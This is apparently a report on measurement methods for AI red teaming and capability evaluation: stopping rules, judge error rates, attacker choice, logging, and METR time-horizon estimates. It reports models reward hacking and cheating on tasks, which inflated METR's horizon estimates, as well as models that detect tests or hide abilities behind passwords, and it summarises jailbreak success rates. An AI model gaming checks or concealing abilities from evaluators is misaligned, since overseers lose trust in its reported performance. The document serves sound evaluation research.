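| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
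| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The estimate for o3 rose from 94 to 119 minutes because of the new tasks. The new software made little difference on those tasks and lowered the estimate on the old ones. The margins of error are wide, so METR also compared the results task by task. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which suggests that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness. METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

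METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR had run two early models on the new tasks in Vivaria before their developer withdrew them, so it could still include both models on the graph. For the oldest models, it joined the old estimates to the new ones.

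For models released since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would slightly change the estimand too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still links to the older data, so readers can compare the two.

### One standard attacker or the strongest for each target

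Evaluators who test several targets have to choose between using the same attacker on all of them and finding the strongest attacker for each. With a standard attacker, budget and judge, a difference in success rates is more likely to come from the targets. But the rates may greatly understate the risk, because a real attacker would look for whatever works on a particular target. In the hijacking experiment, evaluators using a standard set of known attacks would have estimated the risk at 11%.

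Using the strongest attacker gives a better idea of the risk but makes comparisons between targets unreliable. One target may have a lower success rate only because its testers had less time or luck.

OpenAI recommends matching the test setup to the claim, using a shared harness to compare systems and the strongest credible attack to test safeguards. That works when a report makes only one kind of claim, but a regulator may want to know both whether a new model is safer than the last one and whether it is safe enough to release.

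Reporting results from both a standard attacker and the best attacks developed for each model is more useful than reporting only one. Suppose the standard attacker succeeds on 10% of goals against model A and 20% against model B, while the best attacks succeed on 60% and 30%. Model A resists the standard attacker better, but it seems to have a weakness that a determined attacker can exploit. If the report also says that experts spent 200 hours on A and 20 on B, readers will know not to trust B's 30% very much, since more work might have raised it.

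A single standard attacker or harness can favour some targets by accident, so it helps to use several. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were across different harnesses. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the rankings scored 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another. The paper recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. Zhang and colleagues accept either using one fixed harness for every model or testing every model in every harness. Evaluators who pick the best harness for each model should choose it on one set of tasks and report its score on another, as *Harness-Bench* did, because otherwise lucky results will inflate the score.

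Standard attackers also go out of date, because one that is too weak stops being useful even for comparing targets. Under the formula from Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker with an exam score of 60% would succeed 4% of the time against a target scoring 85% and 2% against one scoring 90%, a difference that a test with a few hundred goals could easily miss. An attacker scoring 90% would succeed 50% and 31% of the time against the same targets, and the difference would be obvious.

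Replacing the attacker model between tests makes the results harder to compare. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. With the two attack methods used on every model, the success rate was 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1. But Franco had switched to a newer attacker model between the two tests, because the old one was no longer the strongest available. The higher rate could therefore reflect the change in target, the change in attacker, or both.

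Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole difference. A stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet one method's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This is fair evidence that the targets differ. Franco's second argument, that a better attacker should help every method about equally, is weaker. Most of the increase came from a method that makes a single persuasive rewording of the request. Its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, so a better attacker might help it more than a method with several tries. Franco accepts that the size of the difference is uncertain and says that testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but did not run that test.

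A developer can also train its model against the standard attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, messages that try to override the model's instructions, had a 0.05% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the figure partly reflects training against this attacker. Outsiders can't rerun the test, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to stop criminals from using it.

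An attacker model that runs on a company's server may become unavailable when the company withdraws it. The evaluator can save a copy of a model with downloadable weights, though it will still fall behind newer targets. When replacing it, the evaluator can follow METR's example and run the old and new attackers against the same targets. If the old attacker succeeds on 5% of goals and the new one on 15% against the same model, readers will know that a similar rise on the next model may be due to the change of attacker and not to weaker safeguards.

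## Stopping rules and the selection of results

A stopping rule is the condition that ends a search. A tester may stop at the first success, when a fixed budget runs out, after a long stretch without progress, at a deadline, or when the team is satisfied. The choice can change the reported number even if the judge scores every output correctly. Readers often can't determine the rule from the log alone, because a search that ended at attempt 50 may have reached a preset limit, or the tester may have given up.

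| Stopping rule | Effect on the reported number |
|---|---|
| First success | Leaves the share of goals achieved within the budget unchanged, but makes the success rate per attempt look too high if the tester averages it search by search |
| Fixed budget | Adds no bias, but the result applies only to that budget |
| No progress for a set time | Lowers the success rate, because the attacker abandons goals that needed longer |
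| Deadline | Makes the number of attempts depend on the speed of people and servers; goals late in the list may get less effort |
| Satisfaction of the team | Can push the number either way, depending on what the team hoped to find |

Giving up early can greatly reduce the measured success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and an attacker abandons a goal after 20 failures in a row. The attacker will abandon 36% of goals without a success, but would have succeeded on 92% of all goals if allowed 50 attempts at each.

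Stopping when the team is satisfied is the hardest rule to correct for. Suppose a developer wants to see an attack success rate of 10% or less on 20 goals, and the true chance of success on each goal is 15%. A single test will show 10% or less about 40% of the time. A developer who runs the test up to three times, stopping at the first such result, will get one 79% of the time.

Results can influence when an experiment stops even if nobody means to mislead. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model in rounds to see whether its attacks became more alike. The criterion, fixed in advance, required the attacks to keep less than 75% of their original variety, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that level. All three runs missed it after four rounds and again after eight, in one case by only 0.4 percentage points. Training ended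 after round 12. Tava chose that endpoint partly for budget reasons, but after interim measurements had dropped below the threshold in all three runs. The final checks then met the criterion.

Tava discloses this and calls the intervals nominal, since the usual calculation assumes that the results didn't influence the stopping point. The final checks used newly generated attacks, so they did not just repeat the measurements that had prompted the stop. But the variety had recovered before. In one run it rose from 66% to 83% of its original level within two updates, and stopping at that point would have given a different answer.

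### Averaging searches that stop at the first success

Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability 10%, and an attacker runs ten searches, stopping each at its first success. The searches take 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14, 19 and 32 attempts. A tester might estimate the success rate by dividing one by the number of attempts in each search, which gives 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, and then averaging the ten results. The average is 26%, far above the true 10%.

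The cause is the lucky searches. A search that succeeds at once counts as 100%, which is 90 points too high, while even the unluckiest search can't be more than 10 points too low. For a success probability p, the expected value of this average is:

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If a search stops at its first success after n independent attempts, 1/n overestimates the success rate per attempt on average. When the true rate p is 10%, the expected estimate is p ln(1/p) / (1 − p) = 0.1 × 2.303 / 0.9, or about 26%. Averaging the estimates from more searches doesn't remove this bias, because each estimate has the same bias.

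Dividing all the successes by all the attempts gives a much better estimate, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. This method's estimates are still slightly too high on average, about 11% over many sets of ten searches, because every search ends on a success. Subtracting one from both counts removes the bias. This gives 9/99, or 9.1%, for these ten searches and exactly 10% on average over many such sets.

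The total number of attempts has to include those from failed searches. In the invented case of 7 successes on 20 goals, suppose the seven successful searches took a total of 70 attempts. Counting only those gives a success rate of 10% per attempt. The other thirteen goals took 50 attempts each, and including those 650 failures lowers the rate to about 1%.

Pooling the attempts works less well when goals differ in difficulty, because hard goals use more of the attempts. If half the goals have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other half have 5%, the average is 27.5%, but the pooled rate will be close to 9%. The share of goals that succeed on the first attempt estimates the average without this bias, though it ignores most of the data.

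An adaptive search has no single success rate per attempt, so its report can give the number of attempts on each goal and list which attempts succeeded.

### "We searched and found nothing"

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For example, 300 attempts without a success give an upper bound of about 1%. Kaur traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

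*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter convention, a two-sided interval, which gives a bound of about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 attempts. A report should therefore state which convention it follows. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly with a single fixed prompt and saw no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0.

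A clean result is weak evidence about rare harms. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1% towards one of 0.5%. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would less than double the odds in favor of half a given rate over the rate itself.

The bound is also invalid for goals selected because they had no successes. In the invented case, thirteen of the 20 goals had no successes in 50 attempts each. Pooling those 650 failures gives an upper bound of 0.46% per attempt. But if all 20 goals were equally hard, with a success probability of about 0.86% per attempt, we would expect thirteen to have no successes by chance. The bound would then be about half the true value, because the tester left out the seven goals that had at least one success.

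An adaptive search violates the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose an attacker picks one of ten approaches at random and spends all 300 attempts on variations of it. Nine of the approaches never work, and the tenth always works eventually. The search has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and the formula would then suggest a success rate below 1%. But a new attacker starting from scratch would have a 10% chance of breaking the target.

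The tester can still calculate a bound by treating each whole search as one trial. If ten independent searches all find nothing, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed is 26%. For a single search, however long, the bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative. Even with many searches, the bound does not apply to a more skilled attacker.

The target's behaviour can also make attempts dependent on one another. Kaur considers a model that realises it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole test. All the results then depend on that one decision, so extra attempts add little information. Kaur thinks the most important question this analysis leaves open is how adaptive elicitation performs on rare harms.

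A tester whose search finds nothing can say only that this attacker, with this budget and access, did not succeed against this target. That result is more informative if the same search usually succeeds against weak models. In Kaur's example, a search succeeds 90% of the time against unacceptably risky models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. Finding nothing with this search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

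In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) proposes a similar statement for capability tests, in which the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tests this claim by looking for one. METR also suggests checking the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't bring out an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that it is absent.

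### Reporting the best of many setups

In elicitation, evaluators often try many prompts and settings and report the best score. Searching for a better setup is legitimate, since the aim is to find out what the model can do. The problem is reporting the chosen setup's score on the same tasks used to choose it.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving any task with any of the prompts. The best prompt will score about 63% on average by luck alone, but would average 50% on new tasks. This gap grows as the evaluator tries more prompts, and readers can't estimate it from a report that describes only the winning prompt. Attacks selected by a search for their high scores also tend to do worse on a retest.

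Selecting which results to report can reverse a conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. In a simulation covering 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and rules for handling outliers, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the opposite effect, depending on the combination. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as evidence that the finding was robust.

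In safety testing, evaluators may be tempted to report too low a score, because a developer may prefer its model to look incapable of dangerous tasks. They could stop improving the setup early, or exclude inconvenient successes as technical faults. METR therefore treats a significant drop in the score after evaluators remove or repeat runs as evidence of gaming.

### The UK institute's protocol

The UK AI Security Institute standardised its elicitation experiments with a checklist. Researchers first establish a baseline so they can tell how much a new prompt or tool adds. They also choose a type of analysis and run a pilot, a small trial that can expose faults before the main experiment.

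The checklist also tells researchers to prevent data leakage, which happens when information about the final test items influences the setup. The usual safeguard is to divide the items into three sets with no overlap. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network that refers readers to the UK protocol for detail, suggests these starting sizes:

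- **Exploration:** two to five items, which researchers read closely and experiment with by hand.
- **Tuning:** 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and tools.
- **Evaluation:** 20–30% of the items, which researchers don't look at until tuning is complete and use only for the reported score.

In the example of the 20 equally good prompts, the winner would still score too high on the tuning items, but its score on the evaluation items would be 50% on average. Splitting the tasks makes that score less precise. With 100 tasks, an evaluation set might contain 24, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. If the team dislikes the score and goes back to tuning, those 24 tasks become tuning items, and the team needs new evaluation tasks for the next report.

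Researchers at the AI Security Institute report both positive and negative results, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These reports could also help outsiders interpret a best score, which means something different after three setups than after 300. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms rather than trying to reduce them to fixed rules.

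Even with a split into sets, a team needs a rule for when to stop tuning, and METR's guidelines offer one. Evaluators first fix all "spurious" failures, meaning those that have little to do with ability, such as a truncated instruction or a refusal. They then keep improving the setup until they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or have dealt with the top five and found new types appearing. They run the test set only after that.

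A third party can check from the transcripts whether the rule was followed, although deciding which failures are spurious takes judgement. METR also lets evaluators repair spurious failures that first appear in the test set. This reduces the risk of underestimating a model but weakens the separation between tuning and testing, so a report should give the score before and after the repairs. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

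### Registering a plan in advance

Preregistration means recording the questions, methods and analysis in a time-stamped document before collecting data. Medicine has long required it for clinical trials, and psychology adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications reported statistically significant results. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if registration reduces selective reporting. However, researchers may register different kinds of studies from those they leave unregistered, which could also explain the difference.

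*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) adapts preregistration to AI evaluation. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add the final report and explain any departures from the plan. Private registration is useful in red teaming because publishing the goals and the judge's rules would let a developer prepare for the test.

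Carro and colleagues say that red teaming should aim to estimate risk from the probability and impact of the problems found, rather than to find as many problems as possible. That aim is better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to finding faults to repair.

Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments with AI agents, but much of it applies to adaptive testing. Researchers who use it specify the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the limits on tokens and retries, and how they will treat refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. If the design depends on early results, they write the decision rules beforehand, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

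Vaccaro argues that the low cost of these experiments is the reason to register them, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. This is a reply to the objection that experiments costing a dollar and taking 30 seconds don't need such formality. Sharing the code doesn't solve the problem, since it lets others repeat the published version without revealing the unpublished ones.

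A harder problem is that a tester can run the experiment before registering the plan. In Vaccaro's template, researchers are asked to attest that data collection hasn't begun, which discourages lying but doesn't prevent it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds a check by someone outside the team, who confirms that the registration was complete and time-stamped before data collection. The guidelines concern trials of people using AI, but the same check would work for red teaming if the outsider could see when the team first had access to the target.

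Red-teamers might object that nobody can plan an open-ended search, because its value comes from following unexpected leads. Carro and colleagues answer that registration allows exploration and only shows which decisions came first. But they concede that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory work and very short timelines, and a red team with a week before a release may face both.

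The objection holds for the attempts themselves, but a team can settle the budget, the stopping rule, the judge and the form of the report in a one-page plan before the search begins. For the invented case, the plan could name the 20 goals, the target and the judge. It could allow 50 attempts per goal, with a stop at the first success, and leave the attacker free to choose every message. It could also say whether a server error counts as an attempt, and commit the team to reporting the number of attempts on every goal, including those where no attempt succeeded.

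Such a plan also allows the attacker to continue past the attempt limit. If the attacker sees a promising lead at attempt 50 on an eighth goal, continues, and succeeds at attempt 63, the planned result is still 7 out of 20. The team can report the late success separately as a verified weakness that took 13 extra attempts to find.

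## Judging success and keeping logs that others can check

A tester who follows a good plan exactly can still publish a wrong success rate if the judge misclassifies the outputs. The judge is usually a language model or a small program, because reading tens of thousands of replies by hand is impractical. It can count a harmless reply as a success (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative).

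### How judge errors enter the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, where the judge scores one response to each request. The true rate is the share of responses that a perfect expert would call successes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts. On average, the tester will report:

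expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 46% | 60% |

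The formula gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. The gap arises only because the judge labels B's responses harmful more readily, but a reader would conclude that B is less safe. A larger test would narrow the margin of error without correcting either number.

If the tester knows both error rates, the formula also works backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

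With one response per request, a reported rate of 35% would mean a true rate of about 32% for system A and 8% for system B. Correcting for the judge's errors makes the estimate less precise. Because TPR − FPR is 0.6 here, the margin of error grows by two-thirds, and any uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens it further.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge recognizes 90% of successes but also marks 5% of failures as successes, the tester will report a success rate of about 6%, and roughly five in six of the recorded successes will be mistakes.

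False positives also add up over the many attempts of an adaptive search. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, would record a false success on 39% of impossible goals within 50 attempts. On 20 impossible goals, that is about eight false successes, one more than the seven in the invented case. An attack program guided by the judge's scores may produce even more, since it searches for replies that the judge flags, including harmless ones flagged by mistake.

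In practice, judges' accuracy varies with the target and the attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Other researchers found that measured success rates fell as targets wrote longer responses, which may reflect judge errors that vary with length. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request can make a target reply with incoherent text, which commonly used judges sometimes score as a success.

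### What to report about a judge

A judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until the tester defines success in writing. The chatbot's eleventh reply looked like a password-stealing message, but its important part was vague. One tester might count any attempt, while another might require a message that could fool a customer. Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies seldom state such criteria. This omission is especially serious for stereotyping and hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful.

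A report also needs to state the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. *AdversariaLLM* notes that results judged by general-purpose models are hard to compare across papers because researchers use different models and prompts. Its companion software includes 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their setup differs from the original.

Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations recommend checking a judge again after changing its model, because different models may respond differently to the same prompt (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*). They also warn that automated judges can prefer longer outputs and sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. A judge from the same family as one of the targets could therefore distort a comparison.

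The best evidence about a judge is its agreement with human labels, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting it separately for each target and attack method. The report should include both error rates, since overall accuracy was the same for systems A and B. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing the sample from every category of verdict, including replies the judge did not flag. Ideally, the human raters don't know the judge's verdict or what result the researchers expect. For subjective questions such as harmfulness, several people should label each reply, and the report should include how often they agreed.

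Validating a judge for an adaptive search takes a large sample of human labels. If the judge flags none of 100 replies that people labeled harmless, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, it would mark 78% of impossible goals as achieved within 50 attempts.

An easier safeguard is for a person to read every recorded success, which in the invented case means only seven replies. But rereading only the successes can lower the success rate and not raise it, so someone should also read a sample of the failures.

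### When a model exploits the task

In elicitation, the judge is often a program that checks the model's final answer, and a model can satisfy the program without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI reports that in METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and removing those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

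To find such cases, METR runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores.

Even when reviewers agree that a model cheated, they have to decide how to score the run. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), METR gives three estimates of the time horizon from the same set of runs:

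| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a fault in the test. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and says the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Publishing all three lets readers see that the scoring rule changes the result more than twentyfold.

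Scoring faults can also hide ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where more capable agents did relatively worse. Language models then reviewed the logs without seeing the original verdicts, and the researchers checked each question by hand.

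They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's score is the share of tasks an agent completes in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The accuracy of the doubled score depends heavily on those 25 tasks being faulty. The two averages imply a score of under 2% on the removed tasks, so removing half the test was bound to roughly double the score. If some of the removed tasks were merely hard, the corrected score is too high. An outsider would need the tasks and logs to tell whether they were faulty or hard.

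### What a usable log contains

Dubois and colleagues define a log as any record generated when someone uses an AI system, including inputs, outputs, tool call results, and details such as times and error codes. Kirgis and colleagues add what the judge received, the criteria it applied and the decision it made. For an adaptive search, a log that others can check would contain the following.

| Record | Question it lets an outsider answer |
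|---|---|
| Every attempt in order, including failures, with its goal | How many attempts did each success take, and what would the rate be at a smaller budget? |
| Complete inputs, including the system prompt and text added by the harness | Does the same input still work, and what had the model been told? |
| Complete outputs, tool calls and tool results | Was the output really harmful, and did the model do the task or exploit a fault? |
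| The judge's input, criteria, version and decision | Would another judge agree? |
| Model version, provider, date, settings and safeguards | Is the checker testing the same target? |
| Code version of the attacker, harness and scoring program | Could the code explain a difference between two results? |
| Tokens, time and cost of each attempt | Did every goal and target get the same effort? |
| Errors, retries and excluded runs, with reasons | Did server faults count as refusals, and did exclusions change the rate? |
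| Purpose of each run, such as pilot, tuning or final test | Did the tester pick the reported result from a larger set? |

The complete input to an agent can be hard to recover later. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each supply part of it. Without the full instructions, a reviewer can't tell whether a shortcut the agent took broke the rules.

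Logs should include tool results for a similar reason. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which the model could have used to detect that it was in a test. A log of only the model's messages would have omitted this clue.

Testers should record the purpose of a run before it starts, because they may be tempted later to relabel a disappointing final test as a pilot. They should also keep the raw log when they clean the data. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before analysis, which is reasonable when studying how a model behaves, but an outsider checking a success rate needs to see those runs. In the study of 400 attacks on one target, for example, the full logs exposed a false refusal rate.

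Many existing logs lack this detail. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their critique because the logged data were too coarse to reanalyse. Nobody can tell from a file with one verdict per goal how a method that drew 392 responses would have done with a single response. The new experiments were possible because the Llama 2 models were still available, but if a company has withdrawn a model, the log may be the only evidence left.

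Outsiders can do much more when an evaluator releases detailed data. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data for time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

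Another reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), tested the human times that METR uses to rate tasks. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. The reanalysis did not test for this bias, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data needed to check.

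### Analysing logs at scale

Nobody can read every line of a large log, so researchers increasingly use language models to search it. Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build an automated scanner, validate it and use the results.

They illustrate the steps with 40 hacking challenges, each run ten times. The model scored lower than they expected, and reading some transcripts suggested that it was refusing to take important steps. A keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many refusals, because models word their refusals in many ways. The researchers then wrote a scanner that used a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The scanner matched human labels on 99% of 400 samples.

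That figure comes from one researcher's labels on a fairly objective question, so it provides little evidence about judging harmfulness. Dubois and colleagues also changed the scanner's definitions after reviewing these results, then checked the revised scanner against the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using, whenever possible, a validation set that wasn't used to refine the criteria. Evaluators separate tuning tasks from final tasks for the same reason.

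The acceptable error rate depends on the question. A scanner used to find out whether an agent ever deletes a database can raise many false alarms, because people can check each one, but it must not miss a real case. If the scanner is used to estimate how often agents cheat, false alarms and missed cases both matter. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it did not inflate the score much.

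Researchers can also use logs to study behavior that the original test didn't measure. On τ-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy, for example by giving an improper refund.

An automated log scanner needs checking just as much as the judge it is meant to check. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than performing a long task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. The first point is plausible but depends on the behaviour, since cheating that a model conceals could be hard to spot. Human labels are still necessary, though a well-validated scanner reduces how many transcripts people have to read.

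### The argument for withholding logs

Developers have serious reasons for not publishing complete logs. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Complete logs contain working attacks, personal data, trade secrets and test questions.
2. Publishing this material would cause serious harm.
3. Outsiders can't check a result without a complete public log.
4. Therefore developers should withhold their logs, even though this prevents outside checks.

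Most of the sensitive material in a log is in the text of the inputs and outputs and in the model's reasoning. The order of attempts, the verdicts, the token counts and the dates are rarely dangerous, and code numbers can replace descriptions of the goals.

The second premise combines four different harms. Misuse is the strongest concern when an attack still works on a public system, or when the output contains instructions that would remain dangerous after the system is fixed. Failed attempts are usually less useful to criminals, although some may come close to working. In the invented case, the log has seven successes and at least 650 failures.

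Privacy matters a great deal for conversations with real users, and less when paid testers attack a simulated company with invented customers. Dubois and colleagues advise removing personal information while preparing the logs. A judge can usually assess a reply without real names.

Trade secrets may include system prompts, filter designs and the reasoning of unreleased models. METR thinks it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for such details. But a test through the public service reveals little that a customer couldn't see.

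**Contamination** happens when test questions or answers leak into training data or become available online. Kirgis and colleagues document agents that found solutions to hacking challenges in blogs and agents that browsed to a benchmark's own dataset. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, and METR runs open models on its private tasks only through providers that keep no data. Contamination is a strong reason to protect tasks that evaluators plan to reuse, but an input from an adaptive search may never be needed again as a test, and the developer can use it to repair the weakness.

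Outsiders can check a result without the sensitive text being published. They can recalculate a success rate from verdicts and attempt numbers alone, and a reviewer can read the sensitive text under a confidentiality agreement. Kirgis and colleagues argue that anonymisation and restricted access can address concerns about contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They note that the leaderboards for SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which test agents on software and command-line tasks, have begun releasing logs. This precedent is helpful but limited, because a log of an agent fixing software is much less dangerous than a log of successful attacks.

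### Sharing part of a log

Developers can choose among several partial remedies, which suit different concerns.

| Remedy | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted examples | What the tester counted as a success | The developer chooses the examples and what to remove |
| Access for trusted reviewers | Potentially everything | The public has to trust the reviewers and the terms of access |
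| Delayed release | Everything except, perhaps, a replay | The result may already have influenced a decision |
| Independent rescoring | The judge's verdicts | Missing runs and unfair test conditions may go unnoticed |

Redacted examples are easy to publish, but they can't support a success rate. Redaction may also remove the passage that determines the verdict, so that readers can't tell whether the chatbot's message was convincing or vague.

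Trusted reviewers can see far more. For example, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which was important for spotting cheating and deception. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

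The terms vary between evaluations. For *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. A reviewer's report is more credible if it describes such terms, as both of these reports do, and if the agreement lets the reviewer publish an unfavourable conclusion without revealing the private evidence.

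Delayed release is best for attacks that stop working after a fix. The developer can publish the log once the fix is in place, although the same input may still work on other systems. By then the original target may be gone, so nobody could rerun the attack on it, but outsiders can still rescore the outputs and recalculate the success rate. Delay doesn't help with personal data or with lasting hazards such as weapon instructions, and it protects test questions only until publication.

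Independent rescoring takes less work than repeating a search. The developer gives an outside team the outputs and the written criteria but withholds its own verdicts. The team doesn't need access to the target and may not need to see how the attacker produced the outputs. It then publishes the two error rates and a corrected result.

The remedies work better together. In the invented case, the developer could publish the attempt numbers, verdicts, costs and dates for all 20 goals, and a few redacted examples. An outside team could privately rescore the seven successes and the 650 failed attempts on the other 13 goals. If the team rejected two of the successes and found none that the judge had missed, the success rate would fall from 35% to 25%.

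Reading only a sample of the failures would give weaker evidence. If the outside team read 100 of the 650 and found no missed successes, up to about 3% of the failures (about 19 replies) could still be missed successes, enough to change the result on several goals.

The outside team would also need some assurance that the log is complete. The developer could publish a hash of the full log with its first report, which would expose later changes but not attempts left out from the start. When the tester and the model's provider are different organisations, the provider's usage records can reveal missing attempts. A developer that tests its own model on its own servers has no such outside record, unless it lets reviewers watch the test or work inside the company.

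## Why findings on one model version often fail on another

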